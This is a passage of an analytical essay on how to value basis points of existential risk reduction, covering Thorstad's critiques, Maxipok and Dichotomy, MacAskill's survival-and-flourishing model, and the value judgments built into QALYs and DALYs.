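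If each century is more valuable than the last, a basis point is worth more, but disagreement about r also matters more. Suppose the Nth century from now is N times as valuable as this one. A cut of d is then worth d/r² times the value of this century, so a tenfold disagreement about r produces a hundredfold disagreement about what the cut is worth.

### How cumulative risk can mislead

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this argument to a well-known claim by Bostrom. If a billion people live on Earth at a time for another billion years, about 10^16 lives lie ahead. Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth at least 100 million lives. That calculation holds only if the reduction is in cumulative risk over all 10 million centuries. If risk were constant, it would have to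 be below about 2 in a million per century for humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long. Many researchers who worry about existential risk put it at 15 to 20% this century. Thorstad therefore argues that this seemingly tiny reduction would require risk per century to fall by a factor of around 100,000 and stay that low.

Readers who replied to a blog version of the argument, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Eevee and Thorstad, 2023), pointed out a weakness in it. One of them, Dan Keys, imagined someone who thinks humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. A project would then only have to raise the chance of surviving the next thousand years by one basis point, from 1% to 1.01%, to raise the chance of lasting a billion by 10^−8, even if later risk stayed the same.

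Keys is right about the arithmetic. Humanity has a reasonable chance of a very long future only if the risk per century is near zero, and someone who already thinks humanity has that chance does not need a project to create it. Thorstad answered that expecting such low risk is a strong claim about the future and needs an argument. So the dispute is about how dangerous later centuries will be.

Background risk can also determine whether safety work is more cost-effective than other causes. Thorstad starts with a 2017 estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to remove 1% of the risk from biological catastrophes. In their most pessimistic case, the risk is 2% per century, so the program removes 2 basis points. If 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, the cost is 12.5 cents per year of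 life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total risk of 20% in every century and lets the program reduce it in this century only, the cost rises to $250. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

### When the time factor cancels

None of this affects the ranking of projects that act only on this century's risk. In Thorstad's basic model each is worth d/r, so 1/r cancels when projects are compared, just as the value of the future did. Someone who puts later risk at 1 in 6 per century and someone who puts it at 1 in a million disagree about the value of a basis point by a factor of nearly 170,000, but they rank these projects the same way.

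The factor does not cancel when some projects lower risk permanently. Cutting the risk in every century from r to r − d adds

1/(r − d) − 1/r = d/(r(r − d))

expected centuries, or about d/r² when d is small. Suppose a treaty would cut this century's risk by 10 basis points and then lapse, while a new institution would cut the risk by 1 basis point in every century.

| Risk per century without either project | Treaty | Institution |
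|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 0.6 years | 0.36 years |
| 1 in 100 | 10 years | 101 years |

The treaty is better at the higher background risk, but the institution is ten times better at the lower one, because humanity is then likely to survive long enough to benefit from it. Two people who agree on how much each project reduces risk in every century could therefore still disagree about which to fund if they have different estimates of background risk.

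A permanent reduction in risk can be worth little. At a risk of 20% per century, removing a tenth of the risk in every century adds only five-ninths of a century in Thorstad's model, while removing nine-tenths adds 45 centuries. It is also hard to know how long a reduction will last. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a law restricting the computing power used for AI, which might last only until the next government repeals it. Muñoz Morán suspects that few projects reduce risk for more than 50 years, partly because someone else is likely to do something similar eventually. If another group would have taken the same action four years later, a project whose effects last ten years may deserve credit for much less than ten, though the report leaves open how to divide the credit.

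### SoGive's conversion

The charity evaluator SoGive tried to convert a price for cumulative risk into a price for this century's risk. In its smaller scenario, humanity could last another 800,000 years, 10^14 lives are at stake, and saving a life is worth £5,000. SoGive started from Ord's risk of 1 in 6 per century. It calculated that the risk per century would have to fall to about 11 in 10,000, a drop of 1,656 basis points, to lower cumulative risk from roughly 100% to 99.99%. SoGive then divided the value of one cumulative basis point by 1,656, which gave about £30 billion per basis point of this century's risk.

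The division is hard to justify. The drop of 1,656 basis points has to happen in all 8,000 centuries, but the price is meant for a cut in a single century. The basis points also contribute unequally. Halving the risk to 1 in 12 in every century would leave humanity with a chance of about 1 in 10^302 of lasting 800,000 years, while the last basis point of the drop provides more than half of the total gain.

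Thorstad's formula provides a check on SoGive's answer, since both assume that risk stays constant. Spread evenly over 8,000 centuries, 10^14 lives are 12.5 billion per century. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, reducing risk by one basis point adds 0.0006 centuries, which saves 7.5 million lives, worth £37.5 billion. This is close to SoGive's answer, but only by coincidence, because SoGive's method gives a higher price whenever the possible future is longer, even if the population per century stays the same. Under a constant high risk, the extra length should hardly matter, because humanity will almost certainly not survive that long.

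In SoGive's larger scenario, which has 5 × 10^55 lives over 100 billion years, the conversion gives £1.5 × 10^52 per basis point. The formula gives about £1.5 × 10^47, 100,000 times less. SoGive published the conversion as a tentative attempt and asked readers to help improve the mathematics.

### The time of perils

Many people who think existential risk is high now do not expect it to stay high. On the time of perils hypothesis, humanity is passing through a short dangerous period, and the risk will become very low if it survives. Cutting this century's risk by one basis point then cuts cumulative risk by nearly as much. If the risk is 10% in each of the next three centuries and zero afterwards, for example, the cumulative cut is 0.81 basis points.

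Thorstad accepts that the hypothesis could make risk reduction extremely valuable if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. The table applies the formula from *High risk, low reward* to a one-basis-point cut in risk this century, assuming a 20% risk in each dangerous century. Each entry is the expected gain in years of the present world.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
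|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80 | 41 | 13 | 0.05 |

With 50 dangerous centuries, the later risk makes no visible difference, because humanity almost certainly never reaches safety.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. People think risk is high because new technology is powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some, including Ord, hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the virtues they mention seem too weak. Uniting the world's largest countries, for instance, would lead each government to care about at most twenty times as many people.

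The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about existential risk blame technology. It also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to let others pay. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord put the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century, and a hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach Mars too.

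Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI itself will end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single system that can manage every other risk. This is a large omission because it is one of the main ways people who work on AI expect the risk to fall.

Another objection, made in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, is that Thorstad's argument works only if there is almost no chance of ever reducing risk to almost nothing. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to a later risk of 1 in 6 per century and a 10% chance to one of 1 in a million. A basis point is worth 22 days in the first case and 10,000 years in the second, so on average it is worth about 1,000 years. Using the average risk, about 15%, would give only 24 days. We have to average the value of a basis point, not the risk, and the safest possible futures contribute most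 of that average.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a similar point about constant risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% per century. His fellow economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this was at least ten times too high, which implies a risk of at most 0.01% a year, or about 1% per century. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% a year equally credible should value a basis point as if the risk were about 1.8% per century, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

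Thorstad replies that assigning a probability to a model does not support it. That is fair, but people who reject the hypothesis have to assign it a probability too. A basis point is worth less than a year of the present world only if the chance that risk will settle at 1 in a million per century is below about 1 in 10,000. Thorstad's objections are good reasons to doubt a quick fall in risk, but they do not justify that much confidence. They should carry more weight with someone unwilling to let small probabilities dominate a decision.

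Muñoz Morán calculates what a basis point is worth under combinations of four patterns of risk and five patterns of growth in the world's value. For a project whose effects last five years, a basis point is worth anywhere from about four hours of the present world, if risk and the world's value stay constant, to about 54,600 years, if there is a time of perils and the world's value grows with the cube of time. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers the result by only about a fifth.

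The project in these calculations cuts risk by "one basis point", which Muñoz Morán uses to mean a relative reduction of 0.01%. If the risk is 20%, that is 0.2 basis points in the usual, absolute sense. A funder who compared the report's figures directly with estimates of absolute reductions would then be off by a factor of five, even if both used the same assumptions about the future.

### What an estimate has to state

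Different basis-point figures can be accurate for the same project, so an estimate has to name the event and the period, give the risk without the project, and explain how the project's effect depends on other risks. Suppose a biosecurity team reports that its work will lower the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic before 2100 from 1% to 0.9%. That is a reduction of 10 basis points in pandemic risk. If other dangers before 2100 are independent and total 20%, it is a reduction of 8 basis points in total risk this century. If humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe after 2100, and the project doesn't change that chance, the work reduces cumulative risk by 4.8 basis points.

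## What a measure of survival leaves out

A figure in basis points measures only the chance that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. If humanity avoids one but ends up with a future permanently 20% worse than it could have had, the figure is the same as if everything had gone well.

Bostrom argued for concentrating on that chance anyway. Under his Maxipok rule, people trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if the likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is also most useful in that case, and less useful when many futures in between are about equally plausible.

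William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). It holds that, whatever anyone does, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and one with very high value. They reject Dichotomy and, with it, Maxipok.

Their argument starts by splitting the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The letter x marks the action and b marks a baseline in which the money goes to waste. If a catastrophic future is worth nothing, the action adds

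(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and basis points measure only this term. The second comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

MacAskill and Assadi imagine a time when small terrorist groups can build weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently entrench authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. The gain from lower extinction risk is 0.01 × K_b and the loss from a less valuable future is 0.05 × K_b. The net loss is 0.04 × K_b, which is as bad as adding 400 basis points of extinction risk. Yet measured by survival alone, the government is a 100-basis-point improvement, and a follower of Maxipok would support it.

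### Why surviving futures might differ

This example could not arise under Dichotomy, because no action could make a surviving future noticeably better or worse. One defense of this idea is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time, so one able to reach 1% of the possible value might go on to reach 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who rules the world might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid any moral argument that could change their mind. A more hopeful version of the defense is that very rich future people might spend nearly everything on moral aims even if they care about morality only slightly, because people soon run out of selfish uses for money. But if many people each want to be the richest, they can use up any amount of wealth competing with each other. Moral aims can also be mistaken.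 For example, people might spend everything on temples to their favorite god.

A near-best future might also be easy to reach because value has a ceiling. Suppose a hundred billion people live free and happy lives, with little suffering and a restored natural world. On a common-sense view, no better world could justify trading this one for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of the better one. If value levels off near that level, most futures without a catastrophe might come close to the maximum.

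The value of a good future may level off as it gets larger, but the badness of suffering does not seem to, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so on this view the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Even a minuscule chance of that future would make survival worse than extinction in expectation, which would be a reason to reject Maxipok.

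Dichotomy could instead be true because the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make every other future nearly worthless. The evidence is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, which suggests a narrower range of intensity.

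MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic on this point, but they argue that Dichotomy fails either way, because different groups may control different parts of space. If groups that make the best use of resources hold 30% of them, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum, and any other share is also possible.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that dividing space among a vast number of groups would make the total more predictable, since good and bad territories would average out. That is true if the groups are independent. If 1,000 groups each had a 10% chance of using their territory well, the share used well would nearly always fall between 7% and 13%. But people could still influence the total before the division. For example, a treaty that raised every group's chance to 11% would raise the expected share to 11%.

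MacAskill and Assadi argue that uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because averaging its all-or-nothing distribution with a smoother one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. Dichotomy could still dominate the average if far more is at stake when it is true. They reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point, since a theory with even higher stakes would dominate in turn.

### Lock-in without catastrophe

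The quality of a surviving future matters to a funder only if people today can change it. MacAskill and Assadi think civilization may soon enter a state that it is extremely unlikely to leave, and they consider such a lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction. They therefore reject the skeptical argument that the effects of everything short of extinction, including world wars and dictatorships, eventually fade.

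A government could assign an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to enforce a constitution forever. Unlike a human official, the AGI could keep copies of itself in many places and check its goals against the original version. The first division of space among settlers could also be permanent, because the distances between stars may make a star system easy to defend even against a much stronger attacker.

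Short-lived events could then have permanent effects. A dictator who seizes power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and AGI might arrive before those 30 years are over.

The Forum reader who objected to the argument about dividing space also doubted that fixed goals would keep an AGI's behavior fixed, because the AGI would keep learning about the world and new evidence might change how it understood its concepts. Backups protect a constitution's wording better than its interpretation. Still, a constitution that drifted slowly over a million years would hardly be temporary.

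MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long-term future to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Some of this work would delay lock-in, for instance through treaties that expire unless governments renew them, or a temporary ban on settling space. Other work would improve whatever becomes permanent, for instance by preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of their paper, adds that none of this makes reducing existential risk less valuable in absolute terms.

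### A rule or a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt writes in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies* that maxipok isn't the kind of thing that can be false. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The paper's real target is "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially should adopt the rule as a guiding principle.

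MacAskill and Assadi attack a demanding version of the rule, on which any action that is near-best overall in the highest-stakes decisions must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible benefit might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible benefit from risk reduction. A single good counterexample refutes this version. But Cotton-Barratt points out that someone deciding whether to abandon the rule also needs practical guidance on finding better actions and a reason to expect that looking for them will work out better on average.

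This is a good defense of Maxipok as advice, but a weaker defense of the unit. A funder can set aside a rule of thumb when a proposal looks harmful. A ranking by basis points doesn't show the harm, because it would give a score of 100 both to the world government and to a vaccine that removed the same risk without harming anyone's freedom.

Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible, which is that most things people could lock in with predictable bad effects would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise be. If so, most of these lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, and preventing them would earn basis points. The weaker form still allows exceptions, such as an equal division of space between a civilization that uses it well and one that does not.

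Another reader defended Maxipok on practical grounds. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Funders, too, would probably find it easier to agree on survival than on any richer measure, even if survival leaves out something important.

### Survival times flourishing

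How much it leaves out depends on how good the future is likely to be. MacAskill has complained that the term "existential risk" blurs together two different ways of affecting the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, separates them as surviving and flourishing, and Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, turns the distinction into a formula:

expected value ≈ S × F

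S is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. F is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

Suppose the probability of survival, S, is 0.8, and the value of the future if we survive, F, is 0.1 of the best feasible future. Raising S by one basis point adds 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001 to expected value, S × F. Raising F by 0.001, from 10% to 10.1%, adds 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, as much as 80 basis points of survival. If F starts at 0.9, the same increase in F is worth only about 9 basis points.

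| F | Value of raising F by 0.001, in basis points of survival |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The exchange rate is S/F, so comparing the two kinds of project requires a view about how good the future will be. The value of the future cancels out only when comparing projects that only raise S. Asha and Ben could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to fund a biosecurity team or a group that drafts rules for dividing up space.

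The disagreement would disappear if they could agree on proportional effects. Raising F by 1% of its current value is always worth as much as raising S by 1% of its current value, which is 80 basis points when S is 0.8. This method suits a project that improves every surviving future by the same fraction, but not one that moves a thousandth of space from a worthless use to the best one, because that adds 0.001 to F however good the rest of the future is.

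MacAskill thinks the chance of survival (S) is above 80% and the expected value of the future if we survive (F) is below 10% of the value of the best feasible future. If S were exactly 80% and F exactly 10%, eliminating all risk to survival would add 2% of the best feasible future's value. Raising F to 100% would add 72%, or 36 times as much, and raising it to 12.5% would add as much as eliminating the risk.

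These figures describe the size of the problems, not what a dollar can do about them. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival but also 10 to 100 times harder to improve, and they conclude that the two have roughly similar priority. They are least sure how hard flourishing is to improve, and nobody has a long record of trying to improve it.

Their model also gives a reason to doubt that all basis points of survival are equally valuable. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. A project that averts a catastrophe probably does so in the badly run world, where 95% of catastrophes happen. The future it saves is worth, on average, only 1.9% of the best feasible one.

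An asteroid would threaten both worlds equally, so a basis point from deflecting asteroids would be worth more than five times as much as one from preventing the catastrophes that bad government causes. The correlation could run the other way for AI. If a given amount of computing supports far more capability than people expect, AI takeover is more likely, but the best futures are also better. MacAskill and Trammell think the first effect is stronger overall, but say this is debatable.

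### Where to draw the line

A wider definition of existential catastrophe could capture more of the future's quality. When Linch Zhang asked in 2021 how many dollars a funder should pay for one basis point of existential risk reduction, he used a definition that covered any catastrophe that would permanently hold the value of the future below 50% of what it could otherwise have been. MacAskill and Trammell use a much lower threshold, and count humanity as surviving unless the future's value is almost certain to be within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent regime that produced 10% of the best feasible value would be a catastrophe under Zhang's definition but would count as survival under theirs.

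Wherever the line is, projects that push the future just across it get too much credit. Each project in the table acts on a scenario with a 1% probability and changes the value of the future in that scenario. The table gives that value as a share of the value of the best future.

| Change in the scenario | Basis points, line at 50% | Basis points, line at 0.1% | Value-weighted basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
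| From 0% (extinction) to 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| From 49% to 51% | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| From 1% to 49% | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| From 51% to 99% | 0 | 0 | 48 |

With the line at 50%, the project that moves the future from 49% to 51% scores the same as preventing extinction, though it adds a fiftieth as much value. The last two projects each add 24 times as much value as the 49% to 51% project but score nothing.

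These errors would be harmless if few likely futures fell in the middle. Zhang wondered whether safety researchers would give the same estimates if the line were set at a loss of 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 99% of humanity's potential. One contributor expected to give similar answers for all five, because most catastrophes would destroy far more than 99% of that potential. But they also thought many wonderful, long-lasting futures would fall more than 99% short of it. If so, a very good future and a catastrophe can be on the same side of all five lines, and the difference between them is whether some event caused the loss.

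The last column of the table follows a proposal from the same discussion to define a basis point as 1/10,000 of the difference between a catastrophic future and a near-optimal one. This removes the line and puts projects that improve the future on the same scale as projects that save it. Its proposer thought that value was roughly all or nothing in practice, so on that view the change would matter little.

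For other people, weighting by value would make a large difference. Suppose a vaccine project cuts the risk of extinction by 10 ordinary basis points, while a project on AI governance raises F by 0.001. With S at 0.8, the governance project scores 8 value-weighted basis points whatever F is. The vaccine project's score depends on F. An optimist who puts F at 0.9 gives it 9 and narrowly prefers it, while a pessimist who puts F at 0.1 gives it 1 and strongly prefers the governance project. In ordinary basis points, both would give the vaccine project 10 and the governance project 0.

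They would also have to agree on what "near-optimal" means. Someone who thinks the world of a hundred billion happy people is close to perfect will use a very different scale from someone who thinks the best futures are a million times better.

Another contributor preferred to keep extinction as the standard and ask separately how bad other catastrophes are by comparison. That seems the better compromise. People could agree on the figures for asteroids and pandemics while still disagreeing about how much weight to give dictatorships, and each would state that weight explicitly, much as a QALY multiplies years of life by a weight for health.

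### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures may contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. The risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is known as an s-risk. Zhang's definition covers these futures as well as extinction, so a project that replaced a 1% chance of such a future with a 1% chance of painless extinction would score zero, however much suffering it prevented.

The *Supplement* explains in a footnote that, in the model of survival (S) and flourishing (F), s-risks affect F, because humanity has technically survived and a terrible future is far from zero in value. The same project would then lower S by 100 basis points, so a funder who looked only at survival would consider it harmful.

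Possible future suffering can also make ordinary work against extinction harmful. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one worth −0.2. The average is 0.07, so preventing extinction is good. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that uncertainty about ethics justifies giving bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. At a weight of 4, the average falls to 0.01. At 10, it falls to −0.11, so preventing extinction with vaccines, bunkers or asteroid deflection does harm in expectation. A project that made AI systems less likely to cause suffering would be good at any of these weights.

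MacAskill does not draw that conclusion about extinction, partly because people seem more likely to miss opportunities for good than to create bad outcomes deliberately. The Forum reader who questioned lock-in by AGI also argued that vast numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, because people who would rather die could end their lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates as a threat. A larger exception is beings that cannot end their own lives, which include most animals today and might include digital minds.

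### If another civilization would take humanity's place

The value of preventing human extinction also depends on what would happen without humans. MacAskill and Trammell think that if humans were the only species to die out, it is more likely than not that other life on Earth would develop a civilization in the hundreds of millions of years before the planet becomes uninhabitable. They think there is perhaps a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no civilization came from Earth.

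Suppose others would eventually make equally good use of 75% of the resources that humanity would have used. A pandemic that kills every human would then destroy only a quarter of the value at stake. A hostile AI could do more damage, because it might spread through space, produce nothing of value and keep everyone else out. The table compares three projects, assuming such an AI would take all the resources. Its last two columns give each project's value in basis points of a complete loss.

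| Project | Reduction in existential risk | Value if nobody replaces humanity | Value if others replace 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the risk of a pandemic that kills all humans by 30 bp | 30 bp | 30 | 7.5 |
| Cuts the risk of takeover by an AI that spreads through space by 10 bp | 10 bp | 10 | 10 |
| Cuts the chance that an AI spreads after a takeover by 20 bp | 0 bp | 0 | 15 |

Accounting for who might replace humanity reverses the whole ranking. The project that confines a victorious AI to Earth prevents no existential catastrophe, since humanity has already lost its future, but it ranks first because it leaves the rest of space to others. The discount for pandemics would be smaller for a disaster that also killed most other animals, because fewer species would remain that might evolve to replace us.

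Whether to apply the discount depends on one's values. Clara, who cares only about people alive today, would still rank the pandemic project first, because the pandemic would kill the same 8 billion people no matter who settles the galaxy afterwards.

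## The value judgments inside QALYs and DALYs

Health economists have compared different kinds of benefits in a single unit since the 1970s. A health service may have to choose between a drug that relieves arthritis and a vaccine that prevents a few deaths, much as a funder of safety work chooses between interpretability and legislation. QALYs and DALYs make the health service's choice easier only because their designers decided how bad illness is compared with death, and how much a year of life is worth at different ages and dates.

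### How a QALY is built

One QALY is a year of life in full health. To count QALYs, analysts multiply each year a patient lives by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death, and add up the results. A few conditions have negative weights because people consider them worse than death.

The weights come from people's choices between imaginary lives. *The evolution of the disability-adjusted life year (DALY)* (Chen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2015) describes several methods, including the standard gamble and the time trade-off. In a standard gamble, someone chooses between living with an illness and taking a gamble that leads to either full health or death. If they would accept up to a 20% risk of death, the illness has a weight of 0.8. In a time trade-off, they choose between a longer life with the illness and a shorter healthy one. If they think 8 healthy years are as good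 as 10 years with the illness, its weight is also 0.8.

These interviews are slow, so many studies give patients a standard questionnaire instead, such as the EQ-5D. An algorithm then converts the answers into a weight, using choices that members of the public made in an earlier survey.

Suppose a patient has 10 years to live with a painful condition weighted at 0.6, for a total of 6 QALYs. Treatment A relieves some of the pain and raises the weight to 0.8, which gives 8 QALYs, a gain of 2. Treatment B adds three years of life but doesn't relieve the pain, which gives 13 × 0.6 = 7.8 QALYs, a gain of 1.8. A therefore ranks slightly higher. But if the public had given the untreated condition a weight of 0.7, A would gain only 1 QALY and B would gain 2.1. B would then rank higher, even though neither treatment's effects on the patient have changed.

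Multiplying a weight by a length of time also requires several assumptions about people's preferences, which Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) list in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. The weight of an illness must not depend on how long it lasts, and people must be willing to give up the same share of their remaining life to cure it, whether they have 5 years left or 50. They must also be neutral about risk, so that one extra year for certain is as good as an even chance of two. Studies of such gambles consistently find that people are not neutral. A funder who pays a flat rate per microdoom makes a similar assumption about risk, though at least it concerns the funder's own preferences.

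### Whose preferences count

Patients often rate their own condition less harshly than healthy people rate it. Turner and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of people with paraplegia, who suffer badly at first but gradually adapt and think about their disability less. Healthy people who imagine paraplegia may not anticipate this adaptation.

The difference between public and patient ratings can change which treatments look best. Suppose the public rates life with a disability at 0.5, where 1 is full health, and people who have the disability rate it at 0.8. Curing a patient who then lives 20 years gains 10 QALYs on the public's rating but only 4 on the patients'. Extending a patient's life by 10 years without curing the disability gains 5 QALYs on the public's rating and 8 on the patients'. Using patients' ratings therefore makes extending disabled people's lives look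 more valuable and curing them look less valuable.

One argument for using the public's ratings is that everyone in a democracy should have a say in how society spends its money, while an argument for using patients' ratings is that they know more about the condition. Many health agencies compromise by having patients describe their health and the public rate how bad each described state is.

Basis points of existential risk reduction don't draw on surveys like these, because they have no weights between 0 and 1. Whoever defines "existential catastrophe" decides which outcomes count fully and which don't count at all. In principle, a funder could improve on this by using a standard gamble. If Asha would accept up to a 40% chance of extinction to escape a permanent dictatorship, then for her, preventing the dictatorship is worth 0.4 times as much as preventing extinction. But most of the people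 who would live under the dictatorship don't exist yet, so the funder could only survey the public.

### How a DALY is built

The World Bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study in 1992, and Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez carried it out with a network of more than 100 scientists. Mathers (2020), in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, recalls that the results surprised many health officials, who were used to statistics on deaths. Mental disorders, for example, were among the leading causes of lost health.

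The study introduced the DALY, which counts health lost instead of health gained:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

For each death, the years of life lost are the years the person could otherwise have expected to live. Years lived with disability are the time people spend ill, multiplied by a disability weight, where 0 is full health and 1 is as bad as death. "Disability" here means any loss of health, including an infection. If a disease kills five people who each had 40 years left, and 1,000 others spend a year ill with a disability weight of 0.2, it causes 200 + 200 = 400 DALYs.

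Nobody can observe how long a dead person would have lived, so analysts have to choose a reference life expectancy. The first Global Burden of Disease study used 82.5 years at birth for women, based on Japan, and 80 for men. The 2010 revision used 86 for both. It took the lowest death rate for each age group in any country with more than five million people, and combined these rates into a life table for an imaginary population.

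Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, object to using the same table for both sexes. Women live longer partly for biological reasons, so a woman who dies at 50 loses more years than a man who dies at that age, and a common table understates the burden of disease on women. The 2012 justification for the revision's common table was that society should not aim lower for men's health than for women's, and that medicine might eventually close the gap. Anand and Reddy answer that no such medicine exists yet.

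Using one life table for every country raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues compare two 40-year-old women, one in a poor country who can expect to live 20 more years and one in a rich country who can expect 40. With local tables, the second woman's death would count twice as much as the first's. A common table avoids this, but it exaggerates what a clinic in the poor country would achieve by saving the first woman, since she would still face the other dangers there. Anand and Reddy therefore prefer a country's own life table for choosing between treatments in that country.

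Like the woman in the poor country, humanity would still face other dangers after surviving one. A basis point of cumulative risk accounts for those later dangers, as a local life table does. Valuing a basis point of this century's risk as if humanity would then be safe for a million years ignores them, like using Japanese life expectancy to estimate how much longer a woman in Mozambique will live.

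Setting disability weights requires judging what to measure as well as how bad each condition is. In 1993, experts assigned weights from 0.096 to 0.920 to six classes of disability. For the 1996 version, health professionals made "person trade-offs", such as choosing between extending the lives of healthy people and extending the lives of people with a given condition. Since 2010, the weights have come mainly from surveys in which members of the public are given descriptions of two people and say which is healthier.

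The new question is easier to answer, but it leaves out lost well-being. A blind person may be in excellent health and still be unable to find work, especially in a poor country. Turner and colleagues report that critics consider the weight for blindness too low for this reason. Deciding whether to count lost well-being is similar to deciding whether to count a permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe. In both cases, a narrower definition makes it easier to agree on estimates but excludes the benefit of preventing some serious harms.

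### Discounting and age weights

The original studies also adjusted years of life for when they occur and for how old the person is. At a 3% discount rate, a healthy year ten years from now is worth about 26% less than one today. The age weights give the most value to years in early adulthood. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, justified them on the grounds that the young and the old depend on the adults in between.

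When someone dies at age a, each year they would have lived at a later age x receives the weight

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x) × e^(−0.03(x − a))

The last factor is the discount, and the rest is the age weight. *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* lists these constants as the standard ones. The age weight is about 0.7 at age 5, peaks at 1.5 at age 25, and falls back to 0.7 by age 70. The total loss is the sum of the weighted years that the person would have lived.

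The table applies the formula to three imaginary diseases. It assumes that a newborn girl would have lived another 82.5 years, a woman of 25 another 58 and a woman of 60 another 25. Each entry is the number of DALYs lost, rounded to the nearest 10.

| Disease | No adjustment | 3% discounting | Age weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills 100 newborn girls | 8,250 | 3,050 | 8,720 | 3,310 |
| Kills 120 women aged 25 | 6,960 | 3,300 | 7,210 | 3,930 |
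| Kills 300 women aged 60 | 7,500 | 5,280 | 5,020 | 3,680 |

Each of the three diseases ranks worst in at least one column. Without adjustments, the disease that kills newborns does the most damage. With discounting alone, the disease that kills 60-year-olds does the most, because many of the years a newborn loses are far in the future. With both adjustments, as in the original studies, the disease that kills young women does the most.

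Age weights alone slightly increase the loss from a newborn's death, because a girl who dies at birth also misses the most heavily weighted years. But they give less weight to years in childhood, so a year of illness at age 5 counts for less than half as much as a year of the same illness at 25.

Real diseases show similar effects. *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients* estimated that a group of people with sleeping sickness in Zambia lost 285 DALYs without adjustments, 336 with age weights, and 222 with age weights and discounting. In *Quantifying the burden of disease due to premature mortality in Hong Kong*, age weights alone considerably changed the list of leading causes of premature death. But *Environmental Burden of Disease in Europe* found that the order of nine environmental risks stayed more or less the same.

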